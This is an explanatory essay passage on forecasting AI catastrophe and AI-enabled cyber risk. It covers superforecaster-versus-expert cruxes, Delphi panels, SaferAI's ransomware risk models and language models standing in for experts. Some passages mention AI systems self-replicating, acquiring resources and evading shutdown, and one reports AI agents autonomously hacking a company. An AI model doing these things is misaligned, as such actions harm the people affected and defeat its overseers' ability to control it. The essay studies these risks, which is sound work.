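Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lack of agreement. One was that the groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other's arguments, so they asked participants in a final survey for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group could give the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could give the concerned group's arguments that progress had been faster than expected, that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend (the "alignment" problem), and that competition discourages caution.

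The sceptics could repeat most of the concerned group's arguments, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that they had left out the claim that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This "default-failure" view, which Soares had also urged Carlsmith to consider, determines how the numbers combine.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point moderate and accept that deeper understanding might take longer. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some on both sides still felt misunderstood. The results make it unlikely that the sceptics had never heard the case for worry, but don't rule out that each side kept translating the other's case into its own terms.

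### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have agreed much more once they assumed that a particular event had happened. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. The groups' initial medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
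|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
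| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

The event in the top row was the best shared crux. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of the question about it was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question about 2030. The question names ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, but a similar group's finding would also count.

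The effect was still small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair with the median result among the 121, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, today's estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
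| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are today, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly react. They converge only if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. At the compromise probability of 22% used to calculate the value of discrimination, their disagreement is expected to shrink by 5.35%, measured on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting that percentage from their current gap of 22.7 points gives the report's figure of 21.48 points, while averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7.

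Even this small gain depends on the compromise. Yael's own probabilities give her an expected estimate of 22.9%, which is where she started. If Blake's 15% is the right chance for the crux, her estimate will average about 21.1%, less than two points lower. Blake and Yael disagree somewhat about what evaluators will find, but far more about what the findings would mean for the risk. Whatever they find, Yael's estimate of the risk will be roughly a hundred times Blake's or more.

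The same question is a better crux for another pair, the sceptic Flint and the concerned participant Riley. Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. Answering the question would remove about 23% of their disagreement, because much more of their dispute is about whether AI will have these abilities by 2030.

Members of the concerned group also disagreed with each other about whether such a finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught the problem in time, which helps explain why the group's median in the table is still 25% if the event happens. One sceptic objected that an AI system might barely pass, and that a pass would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

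### Why each side would look at different evidence

The questions that would most change one group's forecasts often would not change the other's. Both groups gave a 5% chance to a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics already doubted that AI systems would develop dangerous goals by default, so a theoretical solution would give them little reason to revise their forecasts.

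The skeptical participants would take more notice of a demonstration, such as a developer having to shut down a power-seeking system or an AI system swinging an election by itself. The question about technology capable of killing everyone also mattered to them, since one of their main arguments was that humans are hard to exterminate. The median concerned participant would learn nothing from the answer, presumably because that group already expected a sufficiently capable AI system to find a way to kill everyone.

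Both groups would pay most attention to people like themselves. Among the questions about 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would not change their forecast. One explained that if these researchers had failed to convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later.

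Deferring to peers in this way can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen something important. But the two sides would believe different people, and a crux of this kind identifies only those people, not the evidence that would change their minds.

Several popular topics mattered very little. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if AI wrote successful apps and academic articles, or if AI became a partisan issue. Sometimes the problem was how a question was worded. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, but a question about four published demonstrations of this had no effect on the median forecasts. One concerned participant said such demonstrations wouldn't be very difficult to produce.

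### How much weight the crux results can bear

The forecasts on individual cruxes are rough. Participants answered two almost identically worded versions of the question about self-replicating AI, spending about ten minutes on one and about an hour on the other. The concerned group's median chance of a positive finding was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the slower one. The sceptics' median was 1% both times, but their median risk of catastrophe after such a finding was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the slower one. This fourfold difference between versions of one question is a reason not to read much into small differences between separate questions. With 22 participants, Rosenberg and colleagues could confidently separate only a few of the strongest cruxes from the rest.

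The conditional questions were also ambiguous. "How likely is catastrophe if this happens?" can be about what the event would cause or what it would reveal. Judging by their explanations, most participants read it the second way. For example, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 8% if someone built a language model that provably never described violence. Several of them explained that such a proof would show that researchers had finally understood how these models work, and that the violent text itself was irrelevant. A government therefore can't use these answers as a list of things to promote or prevent.

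Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk if an event did not happen from forecasters' other answers, so any carelessness in those answers carried over to the result. They also did not ask about several events happening together. One crux might close 5% of a gap, but nobody knows whether ten would close 50% or whether most would provide the same information. For example, if AI can evade shutdown, it can probably also write and release its own software.

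### Agreement over a thousand years

Another explanation was that the two groups differed mainly about the more distant future. Both thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, whether caused by AI alone or by people misusing it.

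| When one of these harms occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The totals are 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Widening the question to include more harms narrowed the gap between their forecasts for the period before 2100 to less than fivefold. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduced the ratio to 1.3, because the sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100.

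The sceptics expected AI to take far longer to become dominant. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said never. The sceptics thought an AI system that could do 95% of mental work would still need people for many uncommon but important tasks, much as unusual situations had held up self-driving cars. They also expected machines to take longer to master physical work than mental work, and thought people might decide not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

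The totals were similar, but the two groups expected the harm to happen in different ways. For extinction intentionally caused by an AI system before 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, a 600-fold difference. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. People who expect similar total harm can therefore want to fund different safeguards, and to fund them in different centuries.

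The thousand-year forecasts also have little evidence to support them, since nobody has a track record over such a long period. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions about the next two years. Tetlock has found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some questions, though they are much less accurate than over short periods. The 30% and 40% are better read as a sign that the sceptics did not consider AI safe than as a measure of agreement about the risk. Several of them said their own low forecasts for this century were still worryingly high.

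### Different starting points

Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups disagreed because of broader differences in worldview, beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

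If this is right, it explains why evidence about 2030 had so little effect. A person's starting point determines how she interprets new evidence, and five or six years of AI news would rarely overturn her general view of how history works.

But this is an interpretation of what people wrote during the project, and some commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted it. One pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, in which case this wouldn't be a worldview and might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions people had to defend. A person who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while a person who predicts a break with it has to explain why in several steps.

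A third commenter's conclusion favours the sceptics. He wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence that it isn't good enough. He would have thought differently if the superforecasters had all raised their forecasts to 1% or 2%. His argument assumes that a good record on elections and wars carries over to a technology without precedent. It would be more useful than repeating the debate to test, as the institute proposes, whether the two groups treat theoretical arguments differently in other debates and whether trust in such arguments correlates with accuracy.

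### The cruxes since 2023

The question about self-replicating AI resolves "yes" if METR or a similar group concludes by 31 December 2030 that leading AI systems can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. It cannot resolve "no" before that date.

In 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that some 700 AI agents at OpenAI had hacked into another company. The incident is relevant but doesn't meet this standard, because hacking is different from replicating or evading shutdown, and the question requires an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities.

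The incident more closely matches another crux, which is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it has sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power. In 2023 the concerned group gave this a 30% chance by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 5%. Whether the incident settles the question depends on whether the agents acted autonomously in the intended sense, and on whether OpenAI disabled the system or only stopped a test. Even a clear "yes" would leave the groups far apart. In 2023 they forecast that it would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate to 0.20% and the median concerned participant's to 30%.

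In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached the gold-medal score on that year's problems, ten years earlier than the superforecasters had expected and five years earlier than the experts had.

This is one question, but it counts against the idea that superforecasters' general caution makes them better judges of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about their estimates of catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century. On some measures of capability, their forecasts were higher than the concerned group's. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, compared with 10% in the concerned group, and the median sceptic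 said that such a result would not affect her forecast of catastrophe.

Faster progress should still give the sceptics some reason to move their date of 2450 earlier, since they argued partly that technology takes longer than its enthusiasts expect. It does not address their doubts about dangerous goals or their view that killing everyone would be hard. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

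### Mapping a debate without the debaters

An adversarial collaboration takes months of work from willing participants. *Why They Disagree* (September 2026 version) describes a less laborious way to locate disagreements. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Two models analysed each text separately, and a third combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each with its supporting premises.

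The models sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. Next they paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and looked for claims that could not both be true. If settling one clash would also settle another, they counted only the first as a "root".

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The table compares the topics the speakers discussed with the points on which their arguments diverged.

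| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement comes from definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who estimate the risk at close to zero and 99% respectively, are a typical pair of opposed experts. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is a useful guide when a mistake might be irreversible.

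In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the clashes were over values. Speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real, which more data on loneliness would not settle. However, the sample was small, and the excess of value disputes over the number expected from the speakers' premises was not statistically significant.

The researchers are reassured that the adversarial collaboration also found disputes about causes and forecasts rather than moral conflict. But this finding is weaker support than it seems, because the participants spent their time estimating probabilities, and two people can do that for months without discovering that they value the outcomes differently.

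The counts also don't show how much each disagreement matters. If two speakers disagree on ten points, a single causal disagreement might account for nearly the whole difference between 1% and 50%. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the models reported the arguments accurately, but the review didn't test whether they correctly identified the roots of the disagreements.

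The method's advantage is its coverage. It compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, including many from people who have never debated each other and might refuse to. But nobody could ask the speakers what they meant, and they had no chance to change their minds.

### What 272 experts agreed on

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* let experts revise their September 2025 answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated the severity of 24 risks, as well as who was vulnerable to each and who was responsible for dealing with it.

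The researchers set a strict test for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. The experts agreed most at the extremes. The test was passed in 81% of cases where the median rating of an actor was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

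The researchers consider the remaining disagreements about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risk. They consider those about responsibility largely normative. Whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do depends on how one thinks about blame and liability, and more data on the systems would not settle it. The researchers did not test this interpretation of the answers, for example by giving the experts new evidence and checking which ratings changed. They also asked for a single rating of responsibility that combined who could act, who should act and who contributed to the harm, and the first and last are partly questions of fact.

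Most experts' middle estimates of severity were close together, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. The disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as misaligned AI, than for familiar ones such as cybercrime. The averages don't show this disagreement. For dangerous AI capabilities, experts on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations carried on as usual, and at about 12% if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic" here meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not comparable with forecasts of extinction.

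The panel is also likely to lean towards concern, because some experts had volunteered and they rated severity only for risks in their own specialities. The procedure did not include pairing worried experts with sceptical ones or asking either group what would change their minds. The researchers suggest adversarial collaboration for the disputes that remained after three rounds. Judging by the 2023 project, this would be more likely to show the experts exactly where they disagree about catastrophe than to bring their estimates together.

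## How are expert judgements turned into numbers for AI misuse?

A risk model of AI misuse needs answers to questions such as how often criminals would get past one particular defence if they had a certain AI system. These questions are much narrower than the ones put to the 272 experts in the Delphi study, and SaferAI, a research organisation, has made one of the first detailed attempts to ask them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

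The analysts first choose scenarios, break each into parameters, and estimate the parameters for the case where no AI is used. They then pick test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how each parameter would change at each score, and combine the answers in a simulation.

### Choosing scenarios and parameters

The team describes each attack by its attacker, target and method, and existing lists of these gave 560 combinations. The team dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favoured attacks that happen often and that AI would probably help with. This left the cyber study with nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The selection favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues accept that AI may make new kinds possible, but expect these to be a fairly small part of the risk over the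 next 12 months.

In each scenario, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 22% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 41% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 18% |
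| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, as in the comparison of Ann and Ben, and the cyber study divides up its increases the same way. Separating the number of groups from the number of attempts lets experts consider both how AI might attract new criminals by making attacks easier and how it might let existing ones attack more often by giving them faster tools.

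The chance of success has the most parts. The cyber study takes them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic, assuming the attacker succeeded at the earlier ones, and the risk model multiplies these estimates together.

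When an attacker has several ways to complete a tactic, the chance of success depends on whether they can try more than one. Suppose one way works 15% of the time and another 10%. If the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 23.5%. If trying one rules out the other, and attackers are equally likely to choose either, the chance is 12.5%.

### Estimating the risk without AI

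For the baseline, the team used incident reports, case studies and statistics from police forces and security companies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. The data are thin because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks. In its notes on one scenario, the team repeatedly warns that the source material is weak.

One expert therefore reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review works, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He disputed all three changed values. For example, the team had cut the chance of success at one step from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he didn't expect this step to be much of an obstacle.

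The test shows that one expert could spot large errors when he was looking for them. The published comments cover only the three altered numbers, so they don't show whether he would also have disputed unaltered ones. He may also have missed smaller errors. When the team raised another probability from 50% to 85%, he called the new figure "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

### Linking test scores to parameters

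Nobody has good data on how much AI changes each of these parameters, so the team looked for measurable evidence to use instead, which they call key risk indicators. They considered experiments comparing people with and without AI help, attempts by specialists to make a system behave harmfully, and reports of real incidents. They chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because evaluators can run them cheaply on every new AI system.

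The researchers selected two of about two dozen cyber benchmarks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to find them. The best AI systems did not yet solve all the tasks in either benchmark, and the researchers could rank the tasks by difficulty. They ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. For BountyBench, they combined several rankings by a language model and had an expert check part of the result.

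Each parameter is paired with one benchmark, and the experts consider about five of the benchmark's tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, they imagine an AI system that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate what the parameter would be if attackers had full use of that system. Their estimates form a curve that relates benchmark score to parameter value. When a developer releases a new system, an analyst can use its score to read the parameter value off the curve without reconvening the experts.

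The curve is less reliable when the benchmark doesn't closely match the parameter being estimated. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the scenarios depend on, so an expert has to guess from a system's hacking skill how persuasive its messages would be. Real systems also sometimes solve harder tasks while failing easier ones, so placing a system on the curve requires some judgement.

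### The IDEA protocol

The team collected the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi process named after its four stages:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model and the background data, then answers every question alone and gives reasons.
- **Discuss.** The organisers collect the answers, pick out the widest disagreements and bring the experts together to discuss them. In the cyber study, superforecasters led this discussion.
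- **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers. Nobody has to agree with the others or change their mind.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers.

For each parameter at each level of AI capability, an expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

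The questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. People who must name both limits first are more likely to consider why a number might be high or low before settling on one. They also state how confident they are in their range, rather than fitting a range to a fixed confidence such as 90%. The range describes their uncertainty about the average, not variation between attacks.

Murray and colleagues estimate that this process takes up to a month of part-time work per risk model. For one model with ten parameters and five tasks for each, an expert had to answer the four questions 50 times in each of two rounds. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about AI's effect on probabilities that were already 85% or more without it. They approached 43 experts for the cyber study, and nine took part. Those experts covered only one of the nine risk models, which describes ransomware attacks on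 small and medium-sized firms.

### From four answers to a distribution

Suppose an expert gives a range of 20% to 60%, a best guess of 33% and a confidence of 75%. The analyst needs a probability curve that fits these answers. For probabilities, the team uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The numbers a and b set the curve's shape, and here a = 3 and b = 5 fit well. The curve peaks at (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), or 33%, and 76% of the area under it lies between 20% and 60%.

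The mean is a/(a + b), or 37.5%. It is higher than the best guess because the expert's range extends further above the guess than below it. This small difference compounds when the risk model multiplies several steps. For five such steps, the best guesses multiply to 0.41% and the means to 0.74%, which is also the average result of a simulation that draws from the whole curve.

Numbers of attackers and amounts of money have no natural maximum, so the team fits them with a related curve called the PERT distribution. Its mean is

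(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

If the fitted minimum is 10 attempts a year, the best guess is 40 and the maximum is 250, the mean is 70. The maximum has a large effect on the mean, although it may be the number the expert thought about least.

The Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats this many times, giving each expert equal weight. Keeping one person's answers together matters because mixing different people's answers can change the result, as it did with Carlsmith's reviewers, where it lowered the average from 17% to 7.6%. The simulation still leaves out some connections between parameters. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it worked more often.

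The output is a probability distribution over the expected yearly damage in one scenario. The team stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, which a regulator could also use when setting risk thresholds.

### What the nine risk models gave

The cyber study compared a world without useful AI, the best systems of autumn 2025, and a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in the risk models. The 2025 systems had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The team assumed that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

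Estimated damage was higher with the 2025 systems than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still with the hypothetical system. The increase did not depend consistently on the attackers' skill. No single factor explained it across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

For ransomware against smaller firms, the human experts expected AI to increase the damage substantially. Their distribution was so skewed that at least three-quarters of the simulated values were below the mean. It also widened as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues describe the sizes of the increases as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

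In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell when attackers used 2025 AI systems. Language models stood in for the experts, and some of their explanations were that current AI would hinder a skilled attacker. But part of the fall came from how the method handles ranges. Suppose the baseline for a parameter has a minimum of 10, a best guess of 40 and a maximum of 250, as before. If the simulated expert raises the best guess to 45 but narrows the range to 20 to 100, the mean falls from 70 to 50. A reader who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that the simulated expert expected AI to reduce the damage.

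The team also used Borgonovo's delta to calculate how much each of the four factors contributes to the uncertainty about the total. This measure compares the distribution of the total with what it would be if one factor's true value were known. All four factors contributed about equally, and knowing any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty.

That result mostly reflects the simulated experts, who filled in most of the risk models. The human experts' answers differed much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than on the probabilities. Their disagreement about these quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Answers about probabilities may have differed less partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already succeed at a step 70% of the time, an expert can't claim that AI would multiply that rate by more than 1.43, but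 can claim that it would multiply the number of attackers by ten.

### What discussion changed

The experts' answers moved a little closer together between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the panel's answers in *Scalable Delphi* and found that a measure of their spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. (Fritz also worked on the cyber study.) Since nobody knows the true values, this doesn't show whether the second answers were better. The experts may have corrected misunderstandings or deferred to confident colleagues.

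Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. Someone who disagrees with equally informed colleagues arguably has a reason to be less sure. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the mean varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. A low correlation might indicate overconfidence, but the expert could also know something that the others don't.

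Some answers were odd enough to raise doubts about the exercise. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and the team suspects the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one parameter, as if the AI's capability made no difference. The experts were answering hundreds of questions and may have made mistakes, or they may have meant these answers.

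With equal weighting, one or two very high estimates can also pull up the mean, as in the earthquake studies. It would be worth recalculating the ransomware total with each expert left out in turn before anyone uses it.

### Many small questions or one large one?

Breaking an attack into detailed steps could make the estimate worse. An expert who has followed hundreds of attacks may know roughly how often a certain kind succeeds without knowing how often each step does. Murray and colleagues point out that a detailed risk model also leaves out routes that nobody thought to list, which an estimate of the whole outcome includes. Fault trees can include an extra term for unlisted routes, but the team set it to zero for simplicity.

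Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions. One might imagine a slow, careful intruder who rarely gets caught, while another imagines a fast intruder who often gets caught but only needs to evade detection briefly. If analysts combine the first expert's answer on one step with the second's on the next, the result may not describe any real attack. Asking about the overall outcome avoids this because the experts all estimate the same thing, even if they imagine different attacks leading to it.

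The team replies that narrow questions are easier to answer, because an expert has fewer things to keep in mind at once, and are more likely to match a benchmark. Unlike a single estimate of the total, a detailed risk model also shows which step limits the attacker, where a safeguard would help most, and where more research would reduce the uncertainty.

In practice, modellers compromise by splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and they leave it whole if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. The cyber study rejected full attack trees, which follow every path through a particular network, because they required too many estimates and there was too little data to support them. Instead, experts estimate one probability per tactic. But an attacker may use the same tactic several times, so the expert has to combine all those uses mentally, which brings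 back some of the difficulty that splitting was meant to remove.

Whether it is more accurate to estimate each step or the total directly depends on how errors combine. Suppose a risk model multiplies ten estimates, each wrong by a factor of 1.5. If each error is equally likely to be in either direction, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If they are all in the same direction, for instance because every expert overrates AI, the product is wrong by a factor of 58. An expert who could estimate the total directly to within a factor of three would do better in both cases.

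Murray and colleagues give reasons for their compromise but don't test it against direct estimates. Ransomware would be a good test case, because insurers and security companies have some data on how often attacks succeed. Researchers could ask one panel for the overall success rate without AI and another for the probability of each step, then compare both results with the data. Panels could also routinely give both kinds of estimate. If an expert's step probabilities multiply to 2% but her direct estimate is 10%, the organisers could ask her which routes are missing from the risk model.

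### Language models as substitute experts

Filling in the other eight risk models would have required thousands more estimates. The team instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and had it answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. They ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

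In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts answered the same questions. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the risk model multiplied the factors, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase was more than ten times as high. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a smaller effect from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though by definition it could solve the easier tasks too. Most of the study's results rely on simulated experts, which the team compared with humans on only this one risk model.

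Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more widely. They hid the score that an AI agent had achieved on a cyber benchmark, showed a simulated panel the scores of other agents, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual benchmark scores, but these figures do not measure agreement with human experts. Panels based on the language models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

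The panels did much worse when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so they must have been using relevant knowledge. But estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new kind of attack. The high correlation on BountyBench also partly reflects differences between its three task types, and within a single type it was 0.71.

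Lorenz and Fritz separately compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study by the SaferAI team, two human panels had estimated the chance of success at one step of an attack, for five levels of AI capability. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by only 5.0 points, so they must have differed from the other's by at least 11.6. How closely GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts therefore depends on which panel it is compared with.

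The human experts noticed that one task in that study was easier than its long solving time suggested. They estimated the chance of success at 30% to 39%, while the language models' estimates were 51% to 61%. The models' estimates may have relied on the solving time without correcting for this.

On the ransomware questions, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 again gave probabilities close to the humans'. For the number of attackers and attempts, GPT-5.1 stayed fairly close, while Opus 4.1 predicted a larger effect from the most capable AI than the humans did. In SaferAI's own study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of such quantities had been too low. The direction of the bias therefore changes with the language model, and perhaps with how the analyst runs the panel, so the analyst can't apply a standard correction.

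One disagreement arose because the human and simulated experts read the question differently. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000. The human experts estimated the ransom when a victim pays. Most of the simulated experts started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000 per successful attack. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question more precisely and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. A human panel could misread a question in the same way, but reconvening one to fix the mistake would take weeks.

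Simulated panels are also inexpensive to rerun when the evidence changes. The researchers repeated a 2019 study in which 22 experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. When they added observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that a simulated panel can respond to new evidence, though not that it responds by the right amount. Before the new observations were added, GPT-5.1's median for 2050 in the scenario with more warming was only about half that of the human experts.

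### Agreement without independent judgement

In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, the choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of specialist role, although the five invented specialists were meant to supply the variety of a real panel. In the first round, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After a simulated mediator summarised the arguments, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points respectively, so the discussion removed most of the variety that the roles had added.

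Using many language models may not be enough either. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers about existential risk, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation five times as large. Answers from newer models were even closer together than those from older ones. In 18% of the explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, which suggests that some were repeating published opinions. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that humans don't have.

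Agreement is good evidence only if the estimates are at least partly independent. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of every pair have correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent estimates. Five simulated experts would count as about 1.1 independent estimates at a correlation of 0.9, and 241 language models would count as about two at a correlation of 0.5. Nobody has measured these correlations for questions about catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers.

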